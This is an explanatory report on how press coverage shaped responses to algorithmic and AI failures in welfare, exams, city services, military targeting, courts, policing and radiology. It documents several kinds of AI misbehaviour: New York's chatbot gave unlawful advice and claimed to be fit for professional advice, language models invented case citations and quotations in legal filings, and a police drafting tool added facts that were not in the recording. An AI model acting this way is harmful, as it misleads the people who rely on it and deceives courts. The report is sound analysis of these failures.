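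Late on January 6, the Sydney Morning Herald published an article by Peter Martin that explained the division by 26 and argued that issuing debts without evidence would break the law. Less than twelve hours later, Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull sent it to Alan Tudge, the minister for human services. Tudge replied that it was "not correct" that the department simply spread the average across 26 fortnights. His reply was misleading at best, because the department did exactly that when people didn't supply better records.

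In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, advised that averaging might be unlawful. A royal commission, a public inquiry that investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023, found that a second legal advice in 2017 was wrong and that officials had pressured the lawyer who wrote it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary in the same department, intentionally misled the ombudsman. Press attention had helped prompt the ombudsman's investigation, which concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful. The department, which had paused the scheme in January, then restarted it.

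The royal commission found that the government chose "to go on the attack in the media against those who complained", a passage quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). Tudge asked for the files of "every single person" who appeared in news reports on the scheme, according to Crikey's account of testimony by his media adviser, Rachelle Miller. His office also gave a journalist personal details about one critic. Miller told the commission that afterwards "there were less people speaking out in the media, which was the intention", in a passage reproduced on the blog North Coast Voices. Miller had helped to run the strategy, so her testimony is unusually direct evidence of its motive.

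Ministers also had reason to ignore the headlines. Miller testified that Turnbull was unhappy with the growing media problem, but that his office reported that the scheme was well received in key marginal seats, according to The New Daily (2023).

The department carried out about 220,000 reviews under the original version of the scheme before 2017 and about 929,000 under later versions, according to the government's response. Roughly four-fifths of the reviews therefore came after the worst publicity. The scheme ended for legal reasons. Australia's solicitor-general advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful, and that November the Federal Court declared a debt against a woman named Deanna Amato invalid. The ministers who wrote the government's response credit the court. Their party had defeated the scheme's defenders in the 2022 election, which may have influenced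 their account, but the dates support it.

The government accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, some only in principle, and promised a single legal framework for automated decisions. In March 2026, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

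### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Alarmed news coverage helped create the Dutch system. In April 2013 a television program reported that Bulgarian migrants were fraudulently claiming Dutch benefits. Politicians demanded a crackdown, and the tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, set up a fraud team. The same year it began using a risk model that learned from past cases which applications looked suspicious. Having a foreign nationality raised an applicant's risk score.

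After that, a strict rule caused much of the harm. If parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare fees, the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) puts the number of parents wrongly accused of fraud at nearly 35,000, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

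Parents and a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began fighting the Dutch tax authority in 2014. In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticized its treatment of a few hundred families, but little happened. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws took up the story in September 2018, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for documents. A junior minister resigned in December 2019. A parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021.

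The uproar that followed the quiet of 2017 is fair evidence that coverage mattered, though reporters and the two politicians also uncovered far more victims than the ombudsman had written about. The resignation did the government little harm. An election was due two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it, and he stayed in office.

Regulation changed more slowly. A national register of government algorithms opened in December 2022, and the following month the data protection authority set up a unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms.

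### Four days in England

When the pandemic closed England's schools in 2020, the government cancelled exams and told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep grades in line with earlier years. Ofqual asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in every subject. Its formula then calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, and assigned them in rank order. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in physics, its best physics student in 2020 was unlikely to get one, however able. Ofqual used teachers' predictions without adjusting them in very small classes, which are more common at private schools.

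Ofqual, the exam regulator, said its grading formula would protect the value of grades. A committee of MPs warned in July that the method might be unfair to disadvantaged pupils. On August 11 Scotland abandoned a similar system, a week after publishing its results. England still published its A-level results on August 13, after the formula had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. Pupils protested, newspapers printed their stories, lawyers prepared cases, and on August 17 the government and Ofqual went back to the teachers' predictions.

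Coverage probably hastened the decision, but other features of the case made a quick reversal easy. Hundreds of thousands of families learned the bad news on the same morning, many pupils were about to lose university places, and a replacement set of grades was already on file. The 700 honest claimants in the imaginary county, by contrast, each lose money on a different day and have no ready alternative.

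The reversal also caused problems that got less attention. The share of A-levels at the top two grades rose from about 28% under the formula to about 38%, compared with about 25% in 2019. Universities had to find room for the extra students, and the next year's applicants had to compete for places with students who had deferred.

### The New York chatbot that stayed online

Mayor Eric Adams announced New York's chatbot for business owners in October 2023 and called AI "a once-in-a-generation opportunity". The bot ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to answer questions about city rules. On March 29, 2024, two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that it gave unlawful advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) includes examples of the bot telling users that employers could take workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords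 could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers.

That month Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business, had told a panel that the bot had "garnered trust". He mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose bad advice had led to a lawsuit and said, "That can't happen to government."

Within four days of reports that its chatbot was telling businesses to break the law, New York City had added a more prominent warning that the bot was a beta product and that its answers should not be used as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. Mayor Eric Adams said he had given the whole story to his staff to fix. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city had chosen to leave the bot online. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this "reckless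 and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the bot would take.

The chatbot was still online when the mayor's term ended. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 with a $12 billion budget gap and called the bot "functionally unusable". It was offline by February 4. In a detail rare in this field, The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that someone on the new mayor's transition team had seen the two newsrooms' reporting and suggested the bot as a possible saving.

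An official source confirmed almost two years later that the news coverage contributed to the decision to end New York City's chatbot. By then the framing had changed from a bot that encouraged lawbreaking to a waste of public money. Ending it would save about half a million dollars against a budget gap of about $12 billion, which suggests that the bot was mainly useful as an example of the previous mayor's spending. The new administration also had a second source, because the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* had questioned the chatbot's accuracy. The wider digital program that included the chatbot had cost more than $100 million.

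### The pilot that Amsterdam opened to reporters

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check in 2019, and its officials knew about the failures elsewhere in the country. The software was supposed to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, and to pick fewer than caseworkers did. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

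In the first tests in 2022, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The team corrected this by changing the weight given to each past case in training. A council of welfare recipients and advocates had already told the city to stop, arguing in March 2022 that the software was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

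In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, and Dutch applicants did worse than foreign ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the extra flags came from a threshold the city could easily have raised, but it had no such simple explanation for the bias.

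In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, stopped the pilot, although the project manager had wanted about another year of testing. He later explained that if the city had continued with a biased algorithm, other parties "would have rightly criticized me", according to the Pulitzer Center article. Groot Wassink expected criticism and thought it would be deserved, so we can't separate his fear of a scandal from his judgment of the software.

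Coverage of one public body seems to have made another more careful. The main investigative articles appeared in June 2025, so they can't have ended a pilot that stopped 18 months earlier. But reporters had been looking at the system since early 2023, and officials had learned from the Dutch scandal what a bad outcome would look like.

News coverage made Amsterdam careful about software in particular. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

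### The Minab strike

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Its selling point was speed when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

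One American missile that day hit a primary school in the city of Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports about 120 children killed, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reports at least 175 people killed, most of them children.

President Trump at first suggested that the United States was not responsible for the strike on an Iranian school. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the New York Times reported on March 11 that military investigators had made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, and that the strike had relied on outdated targeting data. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the main points with its own sources. The military opened a formal investigation that officials expected to take months, according to The Public's Radio's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*.

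The dispute then turned to what had gone wrong. The Decoder, summarizing the Los Angeles Times, describes an intelligence analyst who noticed changes at the site years earlier and wrote a note that went unseen, partly because the military's computer systems didn't share information. Former officials told the news site Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", a remark Military Times repeats. They pointed to outdated data that people had supplied to Maven.

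Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran a model from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, the model had played in the strike. Amnesty International USA accused him of shifting the blame to the military.

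These accounts may all be partly right. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many teams presumably worked in parallel, but that pace leaves little time to check whether a building's database entry is still accurate. A slower process using the same old data might also have led to a strike on the school. Investigators could say which explanation fits, but the Pentagon hasn't published their findings. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reported in July that, after more than 120 days, the administration had neither released the findings nor directly accepted blame. Newsweek reported that nothing had changed by November 26.

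Members of Congress from both parties showed concern, according to Just Security, but use of the Maven system apparently kept growing. Developments Today reports that the Pentagon ordered every branch of the military to adopt Maven by September 2026, on the grounds that targeting in Iran had still been better overall than it would have been without it. Developments Today is a little-known site, and its account needs confirmation.

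### Blaming the algorithm

Only Smart Check, the Dutch risk model, the New York chatbot and the language model inside Maven clearly learned from data. Robodebt was a division calculation, and Ofqual's formula was a set of statistical rules written by its staff. The press still called most of them algorithms or AI, and those words changed who seemed responsible.

In England, blaming the algorithm helped the government. Nine days after the government dropped its formula for exam grades in August 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their grades. But the formula had kept grades near the level of earlier years, as ministers had asked. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned, as did the education department's top civil servant at Johnson's request, while the education secretary kept his job for another year.

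In Australia, the name "Robodebt" was memorable and probably helped people who had received similar letters recognize each other. It also drew attention to the automation. In its defense, the department said that nothing had changed, since staff had averaged incomes for decades. Tudge told Turnbull privately that the real change was to make recipients more responsible for explaining discrepancies. That change mattered a great deal, and automation allowed the department to apply it to hundreds of thousands of people. But the scheme survived because officials ignored or concealed legal advice. Of the 56 recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), two directly concern automated decisions and thirteen concern government lawyers and legal advice.

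The Dutch case is similar. Readers who know it as a scandal about a racist algorithm may not know about the repayment rule, which turned small errors into ruinous debts no matter how officials found the errors.

In the Minab case, the "humans, not AI" explanation protects Palantir, Anthropic and the expansion of Maven, while blaming AI would protect the people who let the data go stale and those who approved the target. New York's officials, by contrast, used AI's novelty to excuse mistakes. The mayor's chief adviser compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service, as if errors were a stage it had to pass through.

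### How well the pattern holds

One guess was that alarmed coverage leads a public body to adopt rules, withdraw its system or turn to secrecy, depending on whether an outside body can compel it to act and whether it can manage without the system. England and Amsterdam withdrew systems they could replace immediately. The Pentagon needs Maven and has kept its findings to itself. Australia's government had counted on the money from Robodebt and misled its ombudsman, but gave way when a court could compel it to. Dutch officials released documents slowly and with large parts blacked out, and rules followed after parliament exposed the officials' conduct.

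New York doesn't fit this pattern. Nobody needed its chatbot, yet it stayed online for 22 months, probably because removing it would have embarrassed a mayor who had promised the best chatbot system in the world. Elsewhere, the pattern is also easier to see in hindsight than it would have been to predict. Before August 2020, an observer might well have said that England couldn't manage without its formula.

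Six famous scandals are also a badly biased sample, because they became famous for the size of the harm or the drama of the response. The sample leaves out agencies that quietly fixed a fault after one local article, and agencies that ignored the article and faced no consequences. Michigan falsely accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, more than the number of parents in the Dutch scandal, but no government fell there as it did in the Netherlands. In Italy, software that assigned teachers to schools in 2016 sent many of them to the wrong places, and administrative courts, rather than a press campaign, established that citizens had a right to know how it worked.

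Even in the famous cases, the press was seldom first to raise the problem. Before the headlines, ombudsmen had questioned Robodebt and the Dutch benefits system, MPs had warned about the exam grades, and welfare recipients had objected to Smart Check. New York is the only one of the six cases where reporters clearly found the problem themselves. Later accounts can give journalists too much credit. The Pulitzer Center article says that a 2023 investigation by Lighthouse Reports eventually forced Rotterdam to suspend a biased welfare model, but the city had stopped using it in 2021, after its own auditors criticized it.

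Coverage seems to have had the most effect when someone with formal power took up the issue, such as the two Dutch politicians or a new mayor in New York. In Australia in 2017, the government held firm and the ombudsman believed its account, so weeks of front-page stories led only to a pause and some redesigned letters and screens.

### Whether fear of the press makes agencies disclose less

Coverage might also change what agencies reveal before anything goes wrong. Public registers of algorithms are a good place to look for this effect, because agencies have to decide what to put in them. The Dutch register opened with over a hundred algorithms from twelve public bodies, according to Compact's *Beyond transparency*. Eurofound's *Algorithm register* (2023) describes the register's purpose as showing whether government algorithms follow the rules.

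*Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) offers the best evidence on how agencies fill in these registers. Nieuwenhuizen interviewed 27 people who build or use the Dutch registers and read 33 policy documents. Public organizations disclosed selectively, and neither watchdogs nor oversight authorities found the registers useful. But she also saw signs that having to write an entry could make an agency more disciplined, and she called the registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise".

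Agencies may disclose selectively for reasons other than fear of the press. In earlier slides on the same research, Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) noted indifference when staff collected the information and "gaming the system" when they reviewed it for publication. Indifference would leave gaps even without fear. Some agencies also have a legitimate reason to be vague. NL Digital Government reports that the Dutch consumer and markets regulator describes certain algorithms only in broad terms because companies could otherwise learn how to avoid detection.

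Amsterdam was open about Smart Check, a sensitive system. Before the pilot failed, the city submitted an entry to the Dutch Algorithm Register describing the pilot, the 15 data points and the training on past cases. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in early 2023, Amsterdam provided them at once, whereas other agencies had resisted for months or years. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes this to the city's confidence that it had built a fair system. A less confident agency might behave quite differently, and press officers elsewhere could reasonably notice that Amsterdam's openness led to a long international article about its failure.

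Agencies may have little to gain from openness with the general public. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, research for the British government, concluded that few people would think to look up information about an algorithm. The most attentive readers of such information are therefore likely to be journalists, campaigners and rivals.

The strongest evidence that bad coverage reduces disclosure comes from Robodebt, where the minister's office tried to stop people from talking to reporters, and from the driverless-taxi company Cruise, whose executives were preoccupied with news reports when they left out the worst part of a crash. The evidence for registers is weak, but researchers could improve it with little effort by saving copies of the Dutch register every week and checking whether entries become vaguer or disappear after a scandal at another agency. Agencies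 would probably edit their entries if they feared bad coverage and leave them alone if they didn't.

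## How coverage changes professional rules in courts, policing and medicine

Lawyers, police officers and doctors who use AI answer to their professions as well as their employers, and a publicized mistake can change what a profession accepts from its members. When outsiders ridicule one member's obvious error, colleagues worry that clients will think less of all of them. Their professional body then issues guidance, which it can write quickly because most of it restates existing duties. Once the guidance is out, members can't easily plead ignorance, so courts and disciplinary boards punish later offenders more readily.

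American courts come closest to this sequence, because of a lawsuit about an airline serving cart.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for research without understanding that it could invent cases, and he did not admit this until May 25, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT*.

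Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges named as authors in the fake opinions. The judge would not have punished them if they had admitted the error at once. He also cited the publicity as a reason against a harsher penalty, so he treated the news coverage as part of the punishment.

Judge Castel relied on an existing rule to sanction lawyers who cited precedents invented by ChatGPT. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool isn't improper in itself, but that "existing rules impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sanctions Issued in Case Where Lawyers Cited ChatGPT-Hallucinated Precedents*.

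Avianca's lawyers told the court in March that they could not find the cases, and few people outside the lawsuit noticed. The New York Times reported the story on May 27. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023) lists what other courts did over the following month.

| Date in 2023 | Judge or court | What the order required |
|---|---|---|
| May 30 | Brantley Starr, Texas | A certificate that generative AI will draft no filing, or that a person will check whatever it drafts |
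| June 6 | Michael Baylson, Pennsylvania | Disclosure of any AI use, and a certificate that every citation is accurate |
| June 8 | Gabriel Fuentes, Illinois | The name of the generative AI tool and how the party used it |
| June 8 | Stephen Vaden, Court of International Trade | The passages that AI drafted, and a certificate that no confidential information leaked |
| June 23 | Court of King's Bench, Manitoba | A statement of how the party used AI |
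| June 26 | Supreme Court of Yukon | The name of the tool and its purpose |

The first order came three days after the story. That timing is about the clearest sign of press influence in this subject, but it isn't conclusive. Reuters reported at the time that Starr had begun drafting his order at a judicial conference where speakers showed a chatbot inventing cases, so the story may only have hurried him.

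Coverage reached some lawyers directly. Chad Ruback, an appellate lawyer in Dallas, told The Texas Lawbook that he first learned that ChatGPT could fabricate information from news of the New York lawsuit.

### The rule that an appeals court declined

Writing the orders quickly caused problems. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* argues that some were vague and others too broad. Baylson's order covered every kind of AI, including search features in legal databases that carry no risk of fake citations. Lawyers might have to ask whether using Grammarly to correct a brief counted. Those who practiced before several judges had to track several different rules, and a disclosure could reveal something about their strategy. The article argues for public notices instead, or for rules that a whole court adopts after hearing comments.

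In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, sought comments on a proposed rule requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that no generative AI had helped to write it or that a person had checked the AI's text. Many of the thirteen comments argued that existing rules already required accuracy. In hers, the lawyer Carolyn Elefant asked whether a lawyer "uses" generative AI if she reads a suggested sentence and rejects it, or if she accepts a draft and rewrites nearly all of it. NYSBA's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* applies her question to a New York bill and lists six consequences that a lawyer who filed the Mata brief in New York would already face.

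The court dropped the proposal in 2024 and posted a reminder instead. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge who had criticized the individual orders, called this a "wise choice", according to Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*.

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest American lawyers' organization, took a similar approach in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. It applied lawyers' existing duties, including competence, confidentiality, candor to courts and reasonable fees, to generative AI. It set no fixed standard for checking AI output, because the checking needed "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". The opinion is advisory, since state courts license and discipline American lawyers. It came fourteen months after the New York Times story, so news coverage probably led the ABA to take up the subject but had little effect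 on what the opinion required.

In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements (Elrod, 2026). The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and admitted to using AI only when the court asked her directly. Elrod wrote that invented citations had become a greater problem "despite numerous news stories", training sessions, scholarly articles and appeals from judges.

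Researchers could study whether the rejected rule would have helped, because many American federal courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. They could compare how often invented citations turn up before judges who require a certificate and before judges in the same court who don't. They would have to account for the fact that a judge who requires a certificate probably also checks citations more carefully and so catches more fakes.

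### Whether publicity reduced invented citations

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began a public database of court decisions about material that AI had invented. It held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin's database includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, apart from a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It therefore counts decisions, many of which ended in a warning, and omits any fakes that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

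In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison expected the Mata story to spread far enough to "inoculate" many lawyers. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, called that hope naive after the database had reached 116 cases, 20 of them from that month alone. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American decisions that involved a lawyer:

| Year | American decisions involving a lawyer |
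|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to October 12 | 361 |

These figures show that one famous case didn't stop the problem, but not that publicity failed, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI each year. If that number grew twentyfold between 2024 and 2025, the risk per filing fell even though the number of cases grew fifteenfold. Judges had also learned what to look for, probably from the publicity.

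Publicity may have missed the lawyers who most needed it. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Solo practices and firms with no more than 25 lawyers made up 90% of the firms responsible. Their lawyers often lack time and support staff. She remarked that some lawyers evidently never read the news stories and then end up in one themselves. But small practices are also common across the profession, and she didn't compare these firms with the profession as a whole, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how much riskier small firms are.

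Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Vaquill AI found that people representing themselves accounted for 885 of 1,492 American entries. The ABA's opinion doesn't apply to them, and a professional body can't embarrass them in front of colleagues. New York judges were not imposing large fines on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

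The count has recently fallen. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in about the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes most of the fall to better AI tools. News interest seems to have declined too, since he used to give four or five interviews a week and now gives fewer. If publicity had been keeping cases down, they should have risen as attention faded.

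Part of the fall may only reflect decisions reaching the database late. The database held about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The current total minus the four 2026 figures is 944, so Charlotin must have added roughly 230 pre-2026 cases after that date. Late additions on that scale could erase much of the apparent decline.

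Counts also depend on who is searching. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales for 2026. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a barrister's running list, which includes suspected cases and earlier years, reached 100 for the United Kingdom in October.

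Penalties have mostly been mild. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that about 28% of the first 719 cases ended in a warning and 19% in a fine, and that most American fines were under $5,000. Courts have been harder on lawyers who hide the mistake. Elrod wrote that the lawyer in *Fletcher* would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming, and Castel had written much the same about the lawyers in *Mata*. In practice, lawyers are now expected to check every citation and admit mistakes quickly.

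Responsibility for catching fake citations is also spreading to opposing lawyers. A California court refused to award attorney fees to lawyers who had not noticed their opponent's fake citations, according to the ABA Journal.

### Errors that a citation check misses

The case that made AI errors in court filings famous involved invented citations, which are unusually easy to detect because a clerk who looks one up finds nothing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes errors that are harder to detect. An AI may cite a real case for a point the case doesn't support, rely on a case that a higher court has overturned, or concede an argument that the client didn't need to give up. A lookup tool catches none of these. A careful reader can catch the misstated case, but only a lawyer who knows the client will notice the needless concession.

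Elrod observed that the problem is now often false quotations from real cases. A narrow check of a brief can achieve little. For example, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that after opponents pointed out invented quotations in a Delaware lawyer's brief, the lawyer's side filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

Rules that only require lawyers to check that a case exists address the error in Mata better than the errors that followed. Florida's rule also requires accurate citation, and Rule 11, which long predates ChatGPT, is broader still. A general duty can cover errors that nobody has anticipated, but a specific rule is easier to remember and enforce, which matters if the problem is that lawyers don't know the danger.

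Disclosure rules have a similar weakness. They identify who used AI but not who checked its work, and they become less informative as AI use spreads, because a judge learns almost nothing from a disclosure that nearly everyone makes. In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year before.

### The judge who announced that he had used ChatGPT

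Judges use these tools too, and in the first famous example the judge disclosed it himself. In January 2023, four months before the Mata story, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that an autistic child did not have to pay fees for his treatment. He quoted ChatGPT's answers to his legal questions in the ruling. He explained that the aim was to save drafting time after checking the AI's information, and that the AI did not replace his decision.

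The ruling made news around the world. Some critics thought a chatbot had decided the case, and Juan David Gutiérrez, a Colombian professor who studies public policy and AI, called for urgent digital literacy training for judges.

Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in August 2024 that Padilla had not violated the family's right to due process, because he had reached the decision through his own legal reasoning. It set out principles for other judges, including openness about the use of AI, responsibility for the result, verification, privacy and a ban on letting AI replace human judgment. It also ordered the body that administers the courts to write guidelines, which came out in December 2024.

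Publicity probably helped the case get reviewed, since the court reviews only a small fraction of such rulings and few people would otherwise have noticed a dispute about therapy fees whose outcome was not in doubt. But the judges drew their principles from constitutional law and wrote them 18 months after the headlines, when they could consider more than one kind of mistake. That may be why the principles cover hidden use of AI and excessive reliance on it, as well as false information.

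Padilla's openness also made him easy to criticize. A judge who consulted ChatGPT without disclosing it would have faced no criticism unless it made a visible error. Two American federal judges were in that position in 2025, when they had to withdraw opinions full of errors. A person familiar with one of the cases blamed a temporary assistant's use of AI, according to ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled, withdrawn opinions*. The federal judiciary already had a task force on AI, which was still considering policies.

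### Police reports

In April 2024 Axon, which makes Tasers and many police body cameras, launched Draft One. It feeds the audio from an officer's camera to a language model, which drafts a report for the officer to complete and sign. Axon advertised that officers in Fort Collins, Colorado, spent 82% less time writing reports.

Early accounts from officers were very positive. In August 2024 the Associated Press described an Oklahoma City sergeant, Matt Gilmore, who got an AI-drafted police report in eight seconds. "It was a better report than I could have ever written," he said. The same article quoted people who doubted that such reports would hold up in court.

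Evidence soon cast doubt on the claim that Draft One saves time. In a randomized trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, Ian Adams and colleagues found that officers with the software finished their reports no faster than those without it. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One and decided against it because it had not saved them much time.

In September 2024 the prosecutors' office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with the help of AI. It had seen a draft that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. An officer who signs such a report has certified something false, and the defense can use that against the officer in later cases. The office was protecting its ability to win trials, and it acted without waiting for a scandal.

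Two state laws followed in 2025. Utah's law, signed in March, requires police agencies to have a policy on generative AI. Any report written with AI's help must include a disclosure and the officer's certification that he or she checked it. California's law, signed in October, also requires disclosure and the officer's signature, and agencies must keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the final report.

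Axon's Draft One did not save the first draft of a police report, so a defense lawyer who finds a mistake can't tell whether the software or the officer made it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, quoted an Axon manager who said that keeping drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

The most memorable error came after both laws, so it could not have prompted either. In December 2025 Fox 13, a Salt Lake City television station, reported that police in Heber City, Utah, had tested AI software that wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because it had picked up the sound of the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Such an obvious mistake is the least dangerous kind, since no officer would sign that report by accident. But an officer could easily sign a report that has a suspect say "I hit him" when the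 recording was unclear. California's law addresses this more common error better than a disclosure rule would, because it lets someone compare the draft with the recording.

In a 2026 English case, judges set a rule for police before the press had heard of the problem, and other officers then learned of it through news coverage. A police officer had given Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would make a judge weep and bring the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but declared that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. In November, the Guardian reported the case and the officer's removal from frontline duty, according to Bot Mutiny.

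### Radiologists

The best-known episode in medicine began in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Reporters repeated the remark for years, usually in stories celebrating the technology, but medical students choosing a specialty could reasonably find it alarming.

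In a 2020 survey by Cherry Sit and colleagues, 49% of 484 British medical students said that AI made them less likely to consider radiology. Bo Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian students and found that 68% expected AI to reduce the demand for radiologists, though only 29% expected it to replace them. Because of this worry, about a sixth of the students who would otherwise have ranked radiology first would not do so.

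Neither survey shows that the headlines were responsible. Students also hear about AI from teachers and one another, and those interested in the subject are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The Canadian students said they valued the views of local radiologists, so a discouraging teacher might have influenced them more than Hinton did. Students who felt they understood AI well were less anxious, which would make sense if the worry came partly from brief secondhand accounts.

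Survey responses also differed from what happened in radiology. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress magazine in September 2025 that American programs offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology training places that year. Vacancy rates were at record highs, and radiologists earned 48% more on average than in 2015. Interest in the specialty had already fallen in the United States before 2016 because of a weak job market, and it recovered in the years after Hinton spoke.

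Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI did become very good at many image-reading tasks, but the mistake was to treat a job as one task. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures, and hospitals order more scans when scans become quicker to read. Demand could still fall as AI improves, but students who avoided radiology in 2017 because of the forecast gave up a well-paid career during a shortage.

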